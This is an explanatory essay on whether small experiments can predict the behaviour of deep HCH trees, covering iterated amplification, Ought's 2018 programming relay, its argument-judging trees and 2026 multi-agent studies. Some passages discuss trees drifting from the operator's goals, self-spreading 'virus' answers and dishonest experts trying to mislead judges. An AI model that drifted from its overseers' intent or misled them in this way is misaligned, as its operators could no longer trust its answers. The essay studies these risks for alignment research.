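# Whether shallow experiments can predict the behavior of deep HCH trees

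## What HCH is, and what it would take to predict a deep tree from a shallow one

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined procedure in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves. The person may put smaller questions to the copies, who may put still smaller ones to further copies, and so on, forming a tree. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in 2016 as part of work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Some plans for training very capable systems treat HCH as the ideal that the trained system should approximate. Nobody can run the procedure at close to full size. So far there are only a few small experiments with people, some language models that split tasks among copies of themselves, and many arguments. Whether anyone can predict the behavior of large trees from small ones is an open question.

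### A definition that refers to itself

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, a repost of the 2016 text) starts with a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

The circularity bothers people at first. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ever ends, since if the real Hugh passes his question to the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, granted that some strategies fail this way, but others don't. Hugh can answer what he is able to and split only the questions that are too complicated. The pieces then get smaller until the simulated Hughs can answer them and pass the answers back up.

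Counting levels removes the circle. Write H(Q, M) for the answer that the person gives to question Q when M is there to consult. Then:

- HCH₀(Q) = H(Q, nobody). Level 0 is the person alone.
- HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ). Level n+1 is the person with access to level n.

Each finite level has one definite meaning, because it is defined using the level below, and level 0 depends on no other level. The unlimited version is any M that equals "the person consulting M", a fixed point in mathematical terms, and there may be many of those. The commenter cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a whole class of solutions when chains of questions can loop, and that ruling out a bad one would take work. The finite levels avoid this problem, so the question is how they behave as n grows.

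### One question, two layers

Suppose Hugh asks whether to repair his old car or to sell it and buy a used one, given that he wants to spend as little as possible over five years. He has fifteen minutes. Each copy at work on a question is a node of the tree, and Hugh, as the top node, asks three subquestions:

- What will it cost to repair the old car and keep it for five years?
- What will it cost to buy a four-year-old car and keep it for five years?
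- What would the old car fetch today, unrepaired?

The first question goes to a copy who splits it again. One copy below prices the gearbox repair at $1,800, another puts routine upkeep at $700 a year, and a third allows $1,200 for the chance of another big failure, which adds up to $6,500 over five years. The copy with the second question also splits it, and gets back $9,000 to buy the replacement, $300 a year for upkeep, and $3,500 from selling that car at the end, for a net cost of $7,000. The third copy answers $800 without help. Hugh, at the top, subtracts the $800 from the $7,000, compares the resulting $6,200 with $6,500, and concludes that he should sell.

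Hugh never saw the $700 figure, which came from a copy two layers down. If that copy had written $600 instead, keeping the car would have cost $6,000 and the advice would have flipped. The copies below him also didn't know that he takes this car up an icy road every winter, unless a question included that fact. Each copy sees only its own question and the subanswers it gets back, and only its answer returns to the node that asked. This arrangement, called isolated context, makes the work divisible, but it also makes a deep tree hard to oversee because no node sees all of it.

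Three numbers describe such a tree. Depth is the number of layers of delegation below the top question (two in Hugh's case), branching is the number of subquestions each node asks, and the third is each node's working time. With a branching of three, a tree of depth d has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ᵈ = (3ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/2 nodes.

| Depth | Nodes, at branching 3 | Total work, at 15 minutes per node |
|---|---|---|
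| 2 | 13 | 3¼ hours |
| 10 | 88,573 | about 11 working years |
| 40 | about 18 quintillion | about 520 trillion years without a break |

People could run the first tree in an afternoon but will never run the last. Even in the last tree, though, an answer from the bottom passes through only 40 nodes on its way to the top. The number of nodes and the length of the chains matter in different ways.

Working time matters too. The fifteen minutes come from *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* by Ought, a research organization that has tested schemes of this kind on people. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a precursor of the HCH post, Christiano gives each node a few days and doubts that a few seconds would be enough. He compares this to a four-year-old, who would have nothing sensible to say about political economy even with unlimited copies. So HCH is a family of trees,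 one for each choice of person and time, as Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on the 2018 post. Intuitions about what a given tree could do differ widely. Christiano was asked about a tree with ten levels, and ten questions and one day per node, which comes to around 1.1 billion nodes, or three million years of work. He guessed that the right person might get from no calculus to general relativity. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to get fluent in calculus.

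Christiano's guess was conditional on nodes being able to use pointers, which are references to material they don't have to read in full. Pointers are one step from plain HCH, now often called weak HCH, toward strong HCH. In weak HCH, a node sends a question, gets an answer, and the exchange ends. In strong HCH, it can also send follow-up messages to the same copy and pass along references to data or to other nodes. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary, Alex Zhu adds a shared external memory and notes that Christiano came to mean the strong version when he wrote "HCH". Strong HCH can do more, but it is harder to test because what a node reads may be the latest message in a long conversation.

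### How a machine could approximate the tree

HCH rests on factored cognition, the broader hypothesis that people can solve hard tasks by dividing them into small parts, each of which someone can do without seeing the whole. Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system this way. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a loop. A person breaks a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the subanswers into an answer. The designers then train the model to predict the answers that the person and model would produce together.

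At first the model's subanswers are noise, so it can learn only what the person manages alone, which is level 0. Once it has learned that, the person helped by the model performs at roughly level 1. The model then learns to imitate level 1, which brings the person it helps to roughly level 2, and so on. Training runs only one layer of delegation at a time, but the final model is supposed to behave like an enormous tree.

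Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that the procedure arrives at HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. In the far more modest 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained models on five algorithmic puzzles, one of which was to apply a fixed shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. Sixteen applications were split into eight followed by eight more, each eight into four and four, and so on. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the true answers, which is a success for the loop. However, a hand-written algorithm did all the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up messier tasks.

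They also include an early measurement of the effect of depth. The team was slightly less accurate at depth d+1 than the model was at depth d, because a right answer at the upper level depended on several right answers at the level below.

### Why anyone wants the deep tree

HCH started as an attempt to define what a person would conclude after thinking a question through properly. Christiano called it "our best way to precisely specify" a human's enlightened judgment for now, though Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of the text, calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. In the precursor essay, considered judgment is judgment that survives its own scrutiny. If Hugh could look up his considered answer to every related question and still gave the same answer to this one, further reflection would not change his views.

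Shimi, in *Epistemology of HCH*, compares HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal for the same job. Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they had all the facts, time to consider every option, and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. That definition gives no hint of how to build a system that meets it, whereas HCH has a structure that engineers can try to approximate step by step.

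That advantage comes without a guarantee that HCH has good properties. Extrapolated volition has them by definition, so a biased result wouldn't count as extrapolated volition. But HCH has whatever properties a tree of hurried copies happens to have. Somebody needs to show that the steps lead where they are meant to, and nobody can observe the end result directly, which is why people want to predict it.

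### Answering well and staying faithful

Shimi distinguishes three ways of looking at HCH. As a philosophical abstraction, HCH is meant to capture intuitions about enlightened judgment, and a critic can object that it misses some. One such objection, based on Joe Collman's argument about debates between AI systems, is that a public-spirited person inside the tree might ignore the question and answer a more important one. As an intermediary alignment scheme, halfway between an ideal and a design, HCH raises practical questions about how closely a program can approximate it and what resources that would take. As a model of computation, it is something like a Turing machine with a person in place of the rules, so theorists can ask which problems it could solve.

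What counts as evidence depends on which of these someone has in mind. Shimi places Ought's experiments under the second perspective and warns against judging them by what they reveal about whether HCH is aligned, because that perspective assumes alignment. The warning seems right for any result reported as a score. If a tree of participants gets 70% of its answers right, that is evidence about what such trees can do, but it leaves open whether a much deeper tree would still try to do what the person at the top wants. The participants' messages might contain some evidence about that, if someone reads them with the question in mind.

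A tree can fail to do what its operator wants even when every node means well. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of nodes proposes more views as a subgoal, and another pursues views without knowing why and triple-counts them. Zhu also describes a well-meaning assistant who delegates to another, who delegates to another, and so on. After a hundred layers, the result by default is an extremely distorted version of what the first person cared about. According to Zhu, Christiano's answer is to rely not just on good intentions but on assistants who constantly doubt whether they are helping and who ask when unsure. Christiano calls this corrigibility, and Zhu says it may turn out not to be robust. It is also harder to achieve in weak HCH, where a node can't ask its parent anything and can only send back its doubt in place of an answer.

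Hubinger describes the hope that human judgment will steer the tree, rather than memetic selection (the tendency of some messages to spread because they are good at spreading). All the nodes are human, so designers who control what those humans do should be able to ensure this.

### The argument for predictability, and two ways for it to fail

One reason for optimism is that every node in a deep tree, as in a shallow one, is the same person with the same few minutes. Someone who knew how that person would respond to every possible input, or the probability of each response, could work out level 1 from level 0, level 2 from level 1, and so on to level 40 without another experiment. They could stop early if levels n and n+1 gave the same answer to every question. The person at level n+2 would then be consulting something indistinguishable from level n, so level n+2 would give the same answers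 as level n+1, and so would every level above it.

Chess is the best case for arguing by induction that a deep tree will answer correctly. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano has the person ask, for each legal move, who wins from the resulting position, while nodes that face a checkmate report it. If the person combines the answers correctly and handles games that loop, then by induction the verdict is right at every depth. We can know this without running the deep tree, because one rule covers every input a node could receive.

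Nobody has the rule for cars and transit systems. Testers have samples of what the person did on some inputs, and they can forecast from those samples only if the inputs in the deep tree resemble the inputs in the test and the test accurately estimates the rates that matter at depth, including rates that look like zero.

The first condition is hard to meet because the top node of a depth-40 tree reads answers written by trees of depth 39, and no shallow experiment can produce an example of those answers. They may be much better or much stranger than anything a tester has seen. Zhu mentions a "weirdly compelling argument" that could make a group of well-meaning nodes behave unpredictably. Christiano's precursor essay describes an extreme case, a "virus" answer that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they were working on. He thought this unlikely in its pure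 form, partly because people answer easy questions directly, but he allowed that harmful effects could spread through a network of questions without copying themselves exactly. Sets of messages that keep leading back to themselves are called attractors. Testers can't try every possible message in advance, because questions and answers in Christiano's essay are files of up to a gigabyte.

Iterated amplification has the same difficulty in training. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions have to cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them. They could arrange this for their puzzles, but they leave it to the system's designer for realistic tasks.

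The second condition concerns how errors add up as a tree grows. Ought observes that the more calls a system makes to its human workers, the more likely one of them is to fail, so reliability has to grow along with capability. Suppose testers run a thousand trees of depth two, 13,000 nodes in all, and see no serious mistakes. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, a single tree of depth ten would contain about twenty serious mistakes.

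Whether twenty mistakes matter depends on how many propagate up the tree. In a toy model, each node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making its own mistake. It also receives three subanswers, and each wrong one makes the node's answer wrong with probability t, the transmission rate. A node's chance of giving a wrong answer is then roughly 3t times the chance one layer below, plus 1 in 10,000. With t = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.9, and mistakes die out about as fast as they arise. With t = 0.4, it is 1.2, and mistakes build up with each layer.

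| Transmission rate | Wrong at depth 2 | Wrong at depth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.027% | about 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.036% | about 31% |

At depth two, it would take hundreds of thousands of runs to tell the trees apart by their final answers, even though at depth 40 one is reliable and the other is wrong almost a third of the time. A better experiment would plant wrong subanswers and measure t directly. This takes far fewer trials, provided that the planted mistakes resemble the ones a deep tree would make, as the first condition requires.

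Christiano similarly compared the problem to computing on unreliable hardware, where success depends on whether the error-correcting step removes more errors than it introduces. His intuition was that careful people would remove more than they introduced. He may be right, but the toy model treats mistakes as independent. Copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes for the same reasons, so asking three of them may be little better than asking one. And although a garage can confirm the price of a gearbox, there is no comparable check on whether a copy forty layers down still weighs money against the danger of an icy road the way Hugh would.

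## Programming in ten-minute turns: the relay experiment of 2018

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a programming game in which each player worked for ten minutes and then handed over to someone new to the problem. At least once, volunteers passed a piece of work along a chain of about forty people. Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on that year's puzzle experiments, had suggested the game after reading Christiano's blog. He wanted to know how much slower work becomes when nobody may spend more than ten minutes on it. Working in ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, while two-week turns sounded much easier.

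The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem in the game. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and started writing a program in a shared code editor. After ten minutes, the next player took over the notes and the program. Work on a problem ended when a player computed the correct answer, which players could check on the website.

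The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, and 25 of the chains grew to more than five people. The programmers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four problems.

Most chains stopped early, which makes the relay look worse than it should beside one person working alone, who could have solved 32 problems in the same time even at ninety minutes each. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns. The longest chain used 41 of them, so the other 39 problems got about an hour each on average. Fifteen problems never got past their fifth player, so they received fifty minutes at most. Someone working alone might not have finished many of those either. Ought made no rigorous comparison with solo work, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient on problems like these.

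### The bug that outlasted the players

The individual chains tell more than the total does.

| Problem | Contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Real progress on the mathematics, but no solution |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Answer off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | No solution |

On Prize Strings, the players quickly built on one another's work. On Pandigital Step Numbers, 41 people spent nearly seven hours without success. The problem asks how many numbers below a very large limit contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighboring digits that differ by exactly one. The players' program used a row of flags to record which digits a number already contained. One line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to "false", and it was still there when the last player finished. Players could check on the website whether an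 answer was wrong, but not which line caused the error, and ten minutes was too short to read a long program closely.

The bug gives a biased estimate of the transmission rate. If each player had a one-in-ten chance of catching it, it would get past twenty players only about 12% of the time, so a bug that lasts that long suggests that the chance was lower. But chains ended when someone solved the problem, so the longest chain was likely to be one with a mistake that nobody could find. A bug that the next player fixed in a minute would have left a short chain and drawn little attention. A fair estimate would need deliberately planted bugs.

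Players got better at handing over their work. At first they left whatever notes they had. Then some began labeling their contributions in square brackets and striking things through, so the next person could see what to read. On a problem about triples of primes, the document became so messy that several players used their turns to tidy it and write out the next steps. One participant later recalled opening ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read. They made the most progress when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the problem.

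Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, drew a similar lesson. He now tries to decide first what each piece of work should return, because the person doing it then needs to know much less. The game had thus moved its players some way toward dividing work into subquestions, as HCH does.

Goldhaber thought there wasn't much to conclude about whether factored cognition works. The groups had found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the mix of people or the software.

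The relay was also a chain, not a tree, which made it easier than HCH in some ways and harder in others. Every player could see the original problem and all the earlier notes, so nobody lacked context like the copy who prices a car without knowing about the icy road. But the document grew with every turn, whereas a node in HCH reads one question and a few subanswers however large the tree is. The 41 players also had to search for bugs one after another, each starting with the notes, while an HCH node that suspected a bug could ask ten copies to check ten parts of the program at once. Ought's later experiments used trees of separate questions and come closer to HCH.

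### Companies as evidence

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that anyone who had worked at a company could have predicted the result. In 2022 he published an attack on factored cognition that he said was harsher than his considered view. A participant had told him that the shared documents were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Prize Strings shows that this didn't always happen, but Wentworth recognized the pattern. He argued that most people in bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because it is rare to find a way of dividing a problem so that the pieces fit together again. He added that anyone who could do this reliably would make a lot of money.

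One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not quite what the owner wants, and the owner can't tell which of their wishes matter legally. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to end up with a better one, even if the lawyer is honest and skilled. People have had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to close that gap.

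A commenter objected that groups achieve things that individuals can't, and that nearly every start-up that sells for more than $100 million has over a hundred employees. Wentworth replied that a hundred people also work a hundred times as many hours as one person. Factored cognition needs the group to succeed without anyone doing a large part of the work. He granted that some tasks, such as assembly-line work, divide well. But a plan to solve AI alignment this way would fail if it ran into even one subproblem that nobody could split.

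Employees also have months or years to learn their jobs, so a company's success is only weak evidence that a tree of people with fifteen minutes each would work. A company's failure is stronger evidence against the tree, unless the company's problems come from something that HCH lacks.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had described one likely cause from his own engineering work. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until their understanding of the task overlaps heavily. He wrote that this is necessary because "all abstractions are leaky". An abstraction leaks when the short description of a part leaves out something that other parts depend on. On his projects, the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who knows only about lasers would struggle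 to see. He would expect the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced by a hundred with a tenth of the time each.

*When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of AI coding agents, contains a small leak of this kind. The researchers split an eight-step calculation so that each agent had one step, and it failed in all ten runs because of confusion over whether to round at every step or once at the end. Rounding 10.4 and 10.4 to whole numbers before adding them gives 20, while rounding their sum gives 21. The choice fell between two agents and neither was responsible for it, so the total could be wrong even if each agent did its own step sensibly. In HCH, the parent would have to think of rounding before writing the subquestions. Once somebody has seen this mistake, one line of instructions prevents it, but it is harder to know how many such lines a realistic task needs and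 whether anyone can write them in advance.

### Shah's reply, and a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, was more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth, although he had expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone had played, he commented on a problem that Shlegeris had proposed, about rearranging the digits of cube numbers. Shlegeris was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours alone. Shah guessed that a relay would take more than fifty times as long, which comes to 250 hours or 1,500 turns, and that it would probably never finish unless some expert could solve the whole thing in one turn. A 45-minute problem seemed more feasible to him. Even there, he thought, the fifth player might simply ignore the first four and work out the answer, which is close to what Wentworth's informant described. (Wentworth remembers predicting failure to Christiano in the summer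 of 2019, but the relay was over by then, so he either had another experiment in mind or has the date wrong.)

Shah and Wentworth agreed about the relay but disagreed about whether HCH would behave like the human groups Wentworth had in mind. Shah gave several reasons to think it wouldn't. People in a typical bureaucracy don't much share its goals, whereas he imagined nodes that simply try to do the task. Outsiders force rules on large organizations that small teams can ignore, but presumably they wouldn't force such rules on the inside of a tree. Because every node is the same, designers can work out an elaborate protocol once and use it everywhere, while a human organization has to teach it to each employee. He suspected that relay players would have done significantly better with a protocol agreed on beforehand, though he wasn't highly confident.

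Shah also pointed to size. If each node asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰, which is roughly ten billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived. He thought the approximation would probably be poor, but that an organization this large could use strategies that no human organization could.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, and said that if HCH depends on them, they should be central to the proposals and somebody should be testing them on people now. He didn't accept the point about size, because as far as anyone can see, bureaucracies get worse as they grow. The trend might reverse at some enormous scale, but people could say that in defense of any scheme that fails at every size they have tried.

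He is right that the number alone proves nothing. The chains in that tree are only about two and a half times as long as the longest relay, and the outcome depends on whether each added layer gains more than it loses. Shah similarly conceded that size is a reason for optimism only for someone who already believes that a small group of fifteen-minute copies beats one copy, a medium group beats a small one, and so on.

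Shah and Wentworth nearly agreed about how teams of their own copies would perform. Shah felt that a team of Shahs would do far better than one, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth also thought a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he could alone. Their intuitions differed more about large groups, at sizes nobody has been able to test. Wentworth said these would be fine too, mostly because they wouldn't end up using very many Wentworths. Shah found a gigantic number of copies harder to imagine, but felt it would probably work.

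### Whether shared goals are enough

Wei Dai, who is skeptical of HCH for other reasons, thought Wentworth had generalized too quickly from human organizations to copies of one person. The economic theories that explain why firms exist, or why monopolies do harm, all assume participants with different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency disappears from the models. Dai asked why shared goals and unlimited free labor would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organizations.

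Wentworth answered partly from his experience at start-ups of around twenty people, who mostly wanted the same thing but still had many coordination problems. He thought the difficulty was as much about information as about motives, since people have to find out whose work was good and what a request will require. He also argued that persuasive messages could spread through a tree of well-meaning nodes. Another commenter described a shared house early in the covid pandemic, where housemates who trusted one another still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They stopped when they agreed to pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection they took, because they no longer had to explain their reasons to each other. Wei Dai replied that laborious explanation may not be a serious problem for HCH, which has labor to spare.

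Experiments on language models can now address part of this dispute, since two instances of one model are copies with no careers to protect. *CooperBench* (2026) compared how often coding agents succeeded alone and in cooperation, across tasks of varying difficulty. On average, agents that had to coordinate lost 41% of their solo capability. The weakest coder, Qwen, lost the least (32%), while MiniMax, a middling coder, lost the most (54%). *AECP* (2026), a proposal for how coding agents should exchange their work, lists the causes that *CooperBench* identified, none of which requires a conflict of interest. Agents didn't account for what a partner had told them about its plans, didn't make changes they had promised, or didn't share facts needed for a joint decision.

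This is evidence against the hope that shared goals will be enough. It is weaker evidence about HCH, because the agents were partners who had to fit their work together without a parent to do it for them. The results also date from January 2026, and newer models may coordinate better.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to the 2018 game. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives in an unfamiliar world and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a 300-character note. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. Depending on the model, the notes failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of the gain from earlier lives. When each new agent instead received the complete record of those lives, the chain did as well as the single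 agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance.

That partly supports Shah. Copies can take over from one another without loss if they can read everything, which human players couldn't do in ten minutes. But nodes in HCH can't read everything either. A rule that takes several lives to notice never gets written down if each writer has seen only one life and the previous note. In weak HCH, a parent might likewise receive five sensible subanswers and miss a pattern that was visible only in the work behind them. The pointers in strong HCH would let the parent look up that work, but reading it would use some of the parent's working time.

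The losses from handovers also depended on difficulty. They vanished in worlds that a model learned within two lives and in worlds that it couldn't learn at all, and were largest in between, so a test on easy tasks alone would have missed them. *CooperBench* similarly found the largest loss at medium difficulty.

*KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper by the developers of a coding assistant, reports that the format of a handover matters. When one session runs out of room, the assistant writes a summary and a fresh session continues from it. A plain instruction to summarize led to poor continuations. The developers got more coherent work by requiring a chronological, step-by-step account with code snippets. This evidence comes from experience, not a controlled comparison, but it fits Shah's guess and the labels and lists that the relay players came up with on their own.

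### What a failure at small scale can rule out

A small tree can fail simply because it is small. In Christiano's chess example, a player with two layers of help can't work out which side wins from the opening position, but a player with enough layers could. The result of four problems out of forty is therefore weak evidence of what a much larger group could do, even leaving aside the chains that stopped after half an hour.

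The causes of failure are more informative, because some of them would go away in a deeper tree and others wouldn't. The ten-page document is a problem of chains, so the stubborn bug is more worrying. If finding the bug takes an hour of continuous reading, no node with ten minutes will find it, however many nodes there are. The tree has to divide the search, perhaps by testing each part of the program separately. One failure by 41 people without training or an agreed method doesn't settle whether people can do this for most tasks. A failure at ten minutes is also weak evidence against trees whose nodes have a day. Shah said he would have been significantly more optimistic about turns of thirty minutes.

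Wentworth argues that some failures would persist at any depth. Someone who knows too little about a field to tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell who would be able to judge, either, so consulting more copies won't help. Likewise, if the person at the top words the question badly, nobody below can know what they meant. One defender of HCH replied that a tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking, with many teams criticizing one another's work. Wentworth responded that the person still has to know how to organize the checking, and that watching the tree won't reveal what it has overlooked unless the observer already knows what to look for.

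Observers of the relay could tell whether an answer was right because Project Euler has an answer key, which is how Ought could count four successes. But the key also meant that every player wanted the number the website would accept, so the experiment gives almost no evidence about whether a tree stays faithful to the person at the top. Players who lost track of the task could also reread the original problem, which a node deep in HCH can't do.

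## Judging arguments one step at a time: Ought's trees of depth zero, one and two

While the relay was still running, Ought also tried real trees, in which each participant had a separate question. It used Mosaic, a web app that shows a participant one question, lets them pose subquestions to others and returns the answers. When Ought (2018) described the app that July, people had tried it only informally and alone. Toward the end of the year, groups of seven to ten volunteers met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each node.

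Ought (2018) reported in its December update that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the trees at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that 90-second turns made the task needlessly frantic, and that it would be better to limit how much each person could read and write.

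To save time, Ought added "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. But participants above an oracle read an answer from one fully informed person instead of from a subtree of hurried people. Such an experiment can test whether people at the top of a tree use good subanswers well, but not whether a deep tree would produce good subanswers.

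### From writing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them judge experts' answers instead. One reason was that dividing up any interesting task in the old way "requires extremely large trees of work" (Ought, *What we do and why*, 2019). Judging is also often easier than solving (anyone can check a finished Sudoku), and if an expert or an AI system can already give good answers, there is no need to assemble them from small pieces of work.

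The new experiments were a game in which a judge had to say, for example, what a music critic thought of an album, but could read only 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one, though neither could lie about quotes. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question got two rival answers, and another judge had to choose between them in the same way. This continued until a judge decided without asking anything.

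These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on one for over two months, in 195 turns, without reaching a verdict. The tree had 42 subquestions, about as many as a complete tree of depth three with three branches per question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single path to explore and concede the rest. At depth ten, with the same branching, this would cut 88,573 nodes to 11. But the verdict would then depend on whether the honest expert could find the path that exposes the lie.

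By October, more than sixty people were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week, so labor was not the only obstacle. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies they found suited only these particular rules and reviews. Ought's staff would now devise the strategies themselves and test them on single-layer trees first.

Machines couldn't yet replace people in this work. Ought trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to split up questions from a dataset called Complex Web Questions, such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system looked up the smaller questions on Google, combined the results and got about 30% of the original questions right. On estimation problems, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the system's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time.

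### How a film review became a tree

The last of the human experiments was simpler than the game. William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought published it in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert, who was an Ought employee, read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and built an argument for it even if it was false. A second expert added rebuttals, which had to be quotes from the review.

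Each of the 51 claims came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, the argument had subclaims, and each subclaim had its own quotes.

Ought measured depth here in layers of evidence, not layers of delegation. At depth 1, a single judge can do all the work. Depth 2 is the first at which one judge depends on a subclaim that another judge checks. In HCH terms, the experiment therefore compares a node working alone with one layer of delegation.

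No judge saw the review or the rest of the tree. At depth 2, some judges saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if every subclaim was true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was.

At least four people judged each step, and a rule combined their estimates. For example, if four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, taking the 25th percentile gives 17.5%, which puts more weight on the judges who had doubts. If the threshold is 50%, the step fails. The method classified the whole claim as false if even one step failed.

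The person judging the main claim never read what the other judges had written, whereas an HCH node would read the answers to its subquestions. Someone who had seen the whole review split the argument into pieces. The experiment can therefore show whether people with little context can check an argument that is already split up, but not whether they could have split it up themselves. Because the judges sent no messages to one another, the experiment also gives almost no evidence about drift or about whether a deep tree would stay faithful to the person at the top.

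### A false claim that passed

One of the trees concerns a film that China had banned. The main claim, in simplified form, is that the reviewer is glad the film's political statement reached a global audience despite the ban. It has four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
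4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

That makes five steps, one for each subclaim and one from the four subclaims to the main claim. All four subclaims can be true while the main claim is false. The fourth sounds almost the same as the main claim, but the reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread, not its politics.

The judges missed the gap, so the claim passed. The second expert couldn't point to the gap because rebuttals had to be quotes, and missing evidence can't be quoted. More layers under the subclaims wouldn't have helped, since the mistake was in the step above them. Someone would have had to divide that step, perhaps by asking exactly what the reviewer was excited about.

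A second failure, on the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists, had a different cause. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. A review might run to 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could have only 200. A sensible judge who saw only the quotes could think the claim more likely true than false, while someone who had read the whole review would give it less than a 10% chance of being true.

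This can happen even when every judge reasons well. Hugh's copies had a similar problem when they priced cars without knowing about the icy road. Ought proposed letting a rebuttal be a claim with its own evidence, so that the second expert could assemble the scattered facts. That is an argument for larger trees, though Ought had not yet tested the change.

### What changed with depth

At depth 0, the judges performed at chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 claims right. So they couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge.

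Ought then looked for settings at each depth that accepted as many true claims as possible, provided that more than 80% of the accepted claims were true.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Two trees are missing at depth 2 because some of their steps had too few judgments. Calling every claim false would have been about 51% accurate. Depths 1 and 2 also did better than depth 0 in a range of other settings, so the quotes and arguments helped.

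The difference between depths 1 and 2 is much less certain. It amounts to accepting one more true claim and one fewer false claim, and Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. If the real accuracies were 65% and 69%, an experiment would need about two thousand separate claims at each depth to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Depth 2 also had some advantages unrelated to delegation. Ought had told the experts to write claims that suited depth-2 trees. Judges of the main claim could see up to 600 characters at depth 2, compared with 400 at depth 1, although some of the extra text was only a template. If one more layer of delegation helped a lot on this task, the benefit should probably have shown up here.

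Another problem is that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and separately for each depth. At depth 1, the best rule used the 30th percentile and a threshold of 69%. At depth 2, it used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, and a threshold of 23%. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, and one very skeptical judge could lead to the claim being rejected. Rules chosen this way would probably do worse on new reviews.

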